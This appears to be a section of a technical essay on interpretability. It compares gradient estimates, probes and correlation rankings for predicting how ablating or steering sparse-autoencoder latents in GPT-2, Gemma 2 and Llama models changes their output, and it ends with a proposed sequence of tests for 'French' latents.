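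### Gradient predictions in four language models

Unlike a neuroscientist, someone studying a language model can look inside the rest of the network. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as each activation changes, and one backward pass computes it for every activation. Multiplying the gradient by the change an intervention makes to the activations predicts the effect on the output, at least if the change is small.

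Guo and colleagues compared these predictions with the results of interventions on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with an autoencoder at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, finding antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. The output was the log-probability of the answer. For comparison, they fitted a probe, a straight line that predicts this output from a latent's strength at the last token. The probe's slope is a rescaled correlation, so if the target were yes-or-no, the squared slope would hold the same information as the variance ratio, apart from scale.

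They then ablated latents one at a time. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall, among ablations that had any effect.

| Model | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe appears to do worse than chance partly because of the scoring. When a latent is inactive at the last token, the probe predicts no change, and the comparison counts this as wrong even if the latent was active earlier in the prompt. Guo and colleagues also fitted probes to values averaged over all positions, which are closer to the pooled activations in a ranking. These probes almost never predicted zero, but they still disagreed with the gradient on the effect's direction in 16 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the type of average.

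The probes also greatly overstated the size of effects. For latents chosen by the size of their slope, the model's response to a small steering step was typically less than 1 per cent of what the slope implied. Choosing latents this way exaggerates the gap, but the median ratio of gradient to slope was still only 2.8 to 4.6 per cent for latents chosen with a separate importance score.

In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B completes the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. The importance score, which accounts for correlations between latents, selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both changes closely. The 23rd latent had therefore been lowering the probability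 of the right answer, an effect that its rank does not indicate.

Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that latents chosen by gradient must have the larger effect on the task. Only one task in one model met this rule. On two other prompts from that task, about Lebanon and Italy, ablating the 23rd latent raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.014 and 0.007.

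Their comparison of selection rules is better evidence. For each task, the team used each rule to choose the same number of latents, up to ten, on one part of the data, then ablated each set on the rest. The table shows the average size of the change in the answer's log-probability, in standard deviations, calculated from their published differences.

| How the latents were selected | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
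|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |
| Difference of class means | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Correlation is the rule closest to the variance ratio, and the gradient beat it on all 28 combinations of model and task. The difference of class means did as well as the gradient on Gemma 2 2B but worse on the other three models. The comparison favored the gradient in one respect, because the gradient rule picked sets of latents whose predicted effects added up, while the correlation rule ignored signs and could pick latents that cancel each other out. The classes and correlations were based on the model's own output. A label such as "French" describes only the input, so a ranking based on it gives even less information about the output.

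### Choosing latents for steering

Steering gives a more practical test of the difference between what activates a latent and what the latent does. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored latents on both in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They first listed the 20 vocabulary tokens that each latent's direction promotes most when read directly as a prediction. A latent's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they greatly amplified the latent while the model read "In my experience," and measured how likely the highest-ranked token on the list became.

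Few latents in Gemma 2 had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. One latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but steering with it did nothing useful, and at high strength the model repeated "school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair.

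The input score is stricter than the variance ratio, because it also requires the latent to promote the tokens that activate it. A French latent, for example, could have a high ratio and a low input score. The finding is a good reason not to assume that the ratio predicts steering well, but because the two scores differ, it doesn't measure how well the ratio does so.

Arad and colleagues report that discarding latents with low output scores makes steering two to three times as effective. They compare their results with published figures from AxBench, a steering benchmark in which a language model rates the steered text from 0 to 2. Their own run without a filter scored higher than the published figures, and the strictest filter raised that run's score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

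In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (October 2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and compared each autoencoder as a whole. They measured interpretability by how well a language model, given a description of a latent, could predict which texts would activate it. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30. This means that of two autoencoders picked at random, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

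They also selected latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Based on the averages for the three models, steering scores were 13 to 41 per cent higher than when latents were selected by output score, though the paper's headline figure is 52.52 per cent. For each autoencoder, they tried several groups of latents and kept the best, which would raise the score somewhat even if the measure were uninformative.

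The percentage gain from this selection was almost uncorrelated with interpretability (−0.07). But the gain depends on how well each autoencoder steered before the selection, so this result doesn't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability is irrelevant for the most effective latents. Still, neither correlation supports choosing latents for steering only because their activations are easy to understand.

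### From a ranking to an experiment

Rankings are usually defended as a first filter that takes little compute. Guo and colleagues accept that scores of this kind are useful for finding candidate features, and there is evidence that these candidates can affect the network's output. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered two language models with latents chosen by four statistical scores, including the difference of means and mutual information. On Llama 2 7B, steering raised the success rate for changing the sentiment of a text from 38 per cent to between 45 and 66 per cent.

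The filter also discards useful latents. When an autoencoder splits a concept across several latents, some of them rank low even though steering with them works well. Liu and colleagues therefore kept the top latents and replaced some of the rest with latents that had similar directions. This improved the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, score and task, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points.

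Ablating each of 16,384 latents separately on 1,000 texts would take about 16 million runs of the model, but gradients can estimate the effects of all the latents with 1,000 backward passes. Saving compute is therefore a weaker reason than it may seem to rank latents by the variance ratio instead of by their effect on the output. A stronger reason is that the gradient does not show what a latent represents. A latent could affect French output because it responds to French, to accented letters or to the end of a sentence. The ratio helps to separate these possibilities, so the two measures work best together.

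For a ranking of French latents, a sensible sequence of tests would be:

1. Choose an output that should depend on the language, such as the log-probability of a French continuation minus that of its English translation.
2. On held-out texts, use gradients to estimate how ablating each latent would change this output. Include latents with low ratios, since some of them may matter only in combination or act mainly on the output.
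3. Ablate the most promising latents, first one at a time and then together with others that have similar directions. Record the effects on French and other texts separately.
4. Ablate random latents that change the activations by a similar amount, for comparison.
5. Repeat the ablations with each latent fixed at its mean. In their CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that this did more damage than fixing units at zero.
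6. If the goal is steering, try several strengths and read the resulting text.

Gradients cannot replace the last step. Guo and colleagues tested whether the gradient identified the latent with the strongest steering response per unit of change in 28 combinations of model and task. It did so in all 28 when the latent was steered by one standard deviation of its normal variation, in 16 when it was steered by its highest observed activation, and in only 5 when it was steered by five times that activation. Random choice would succeed in about 3 on average.

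In their paper on falsifiability, Leavitt and Morcos urge researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. For the French latents, a researcher might predict that ablating the top five will lower the French output on French texts at least twice as much as ablating five random latents, with almost no effect on English texts. If the prediction fails, the latents could still detect French text well.
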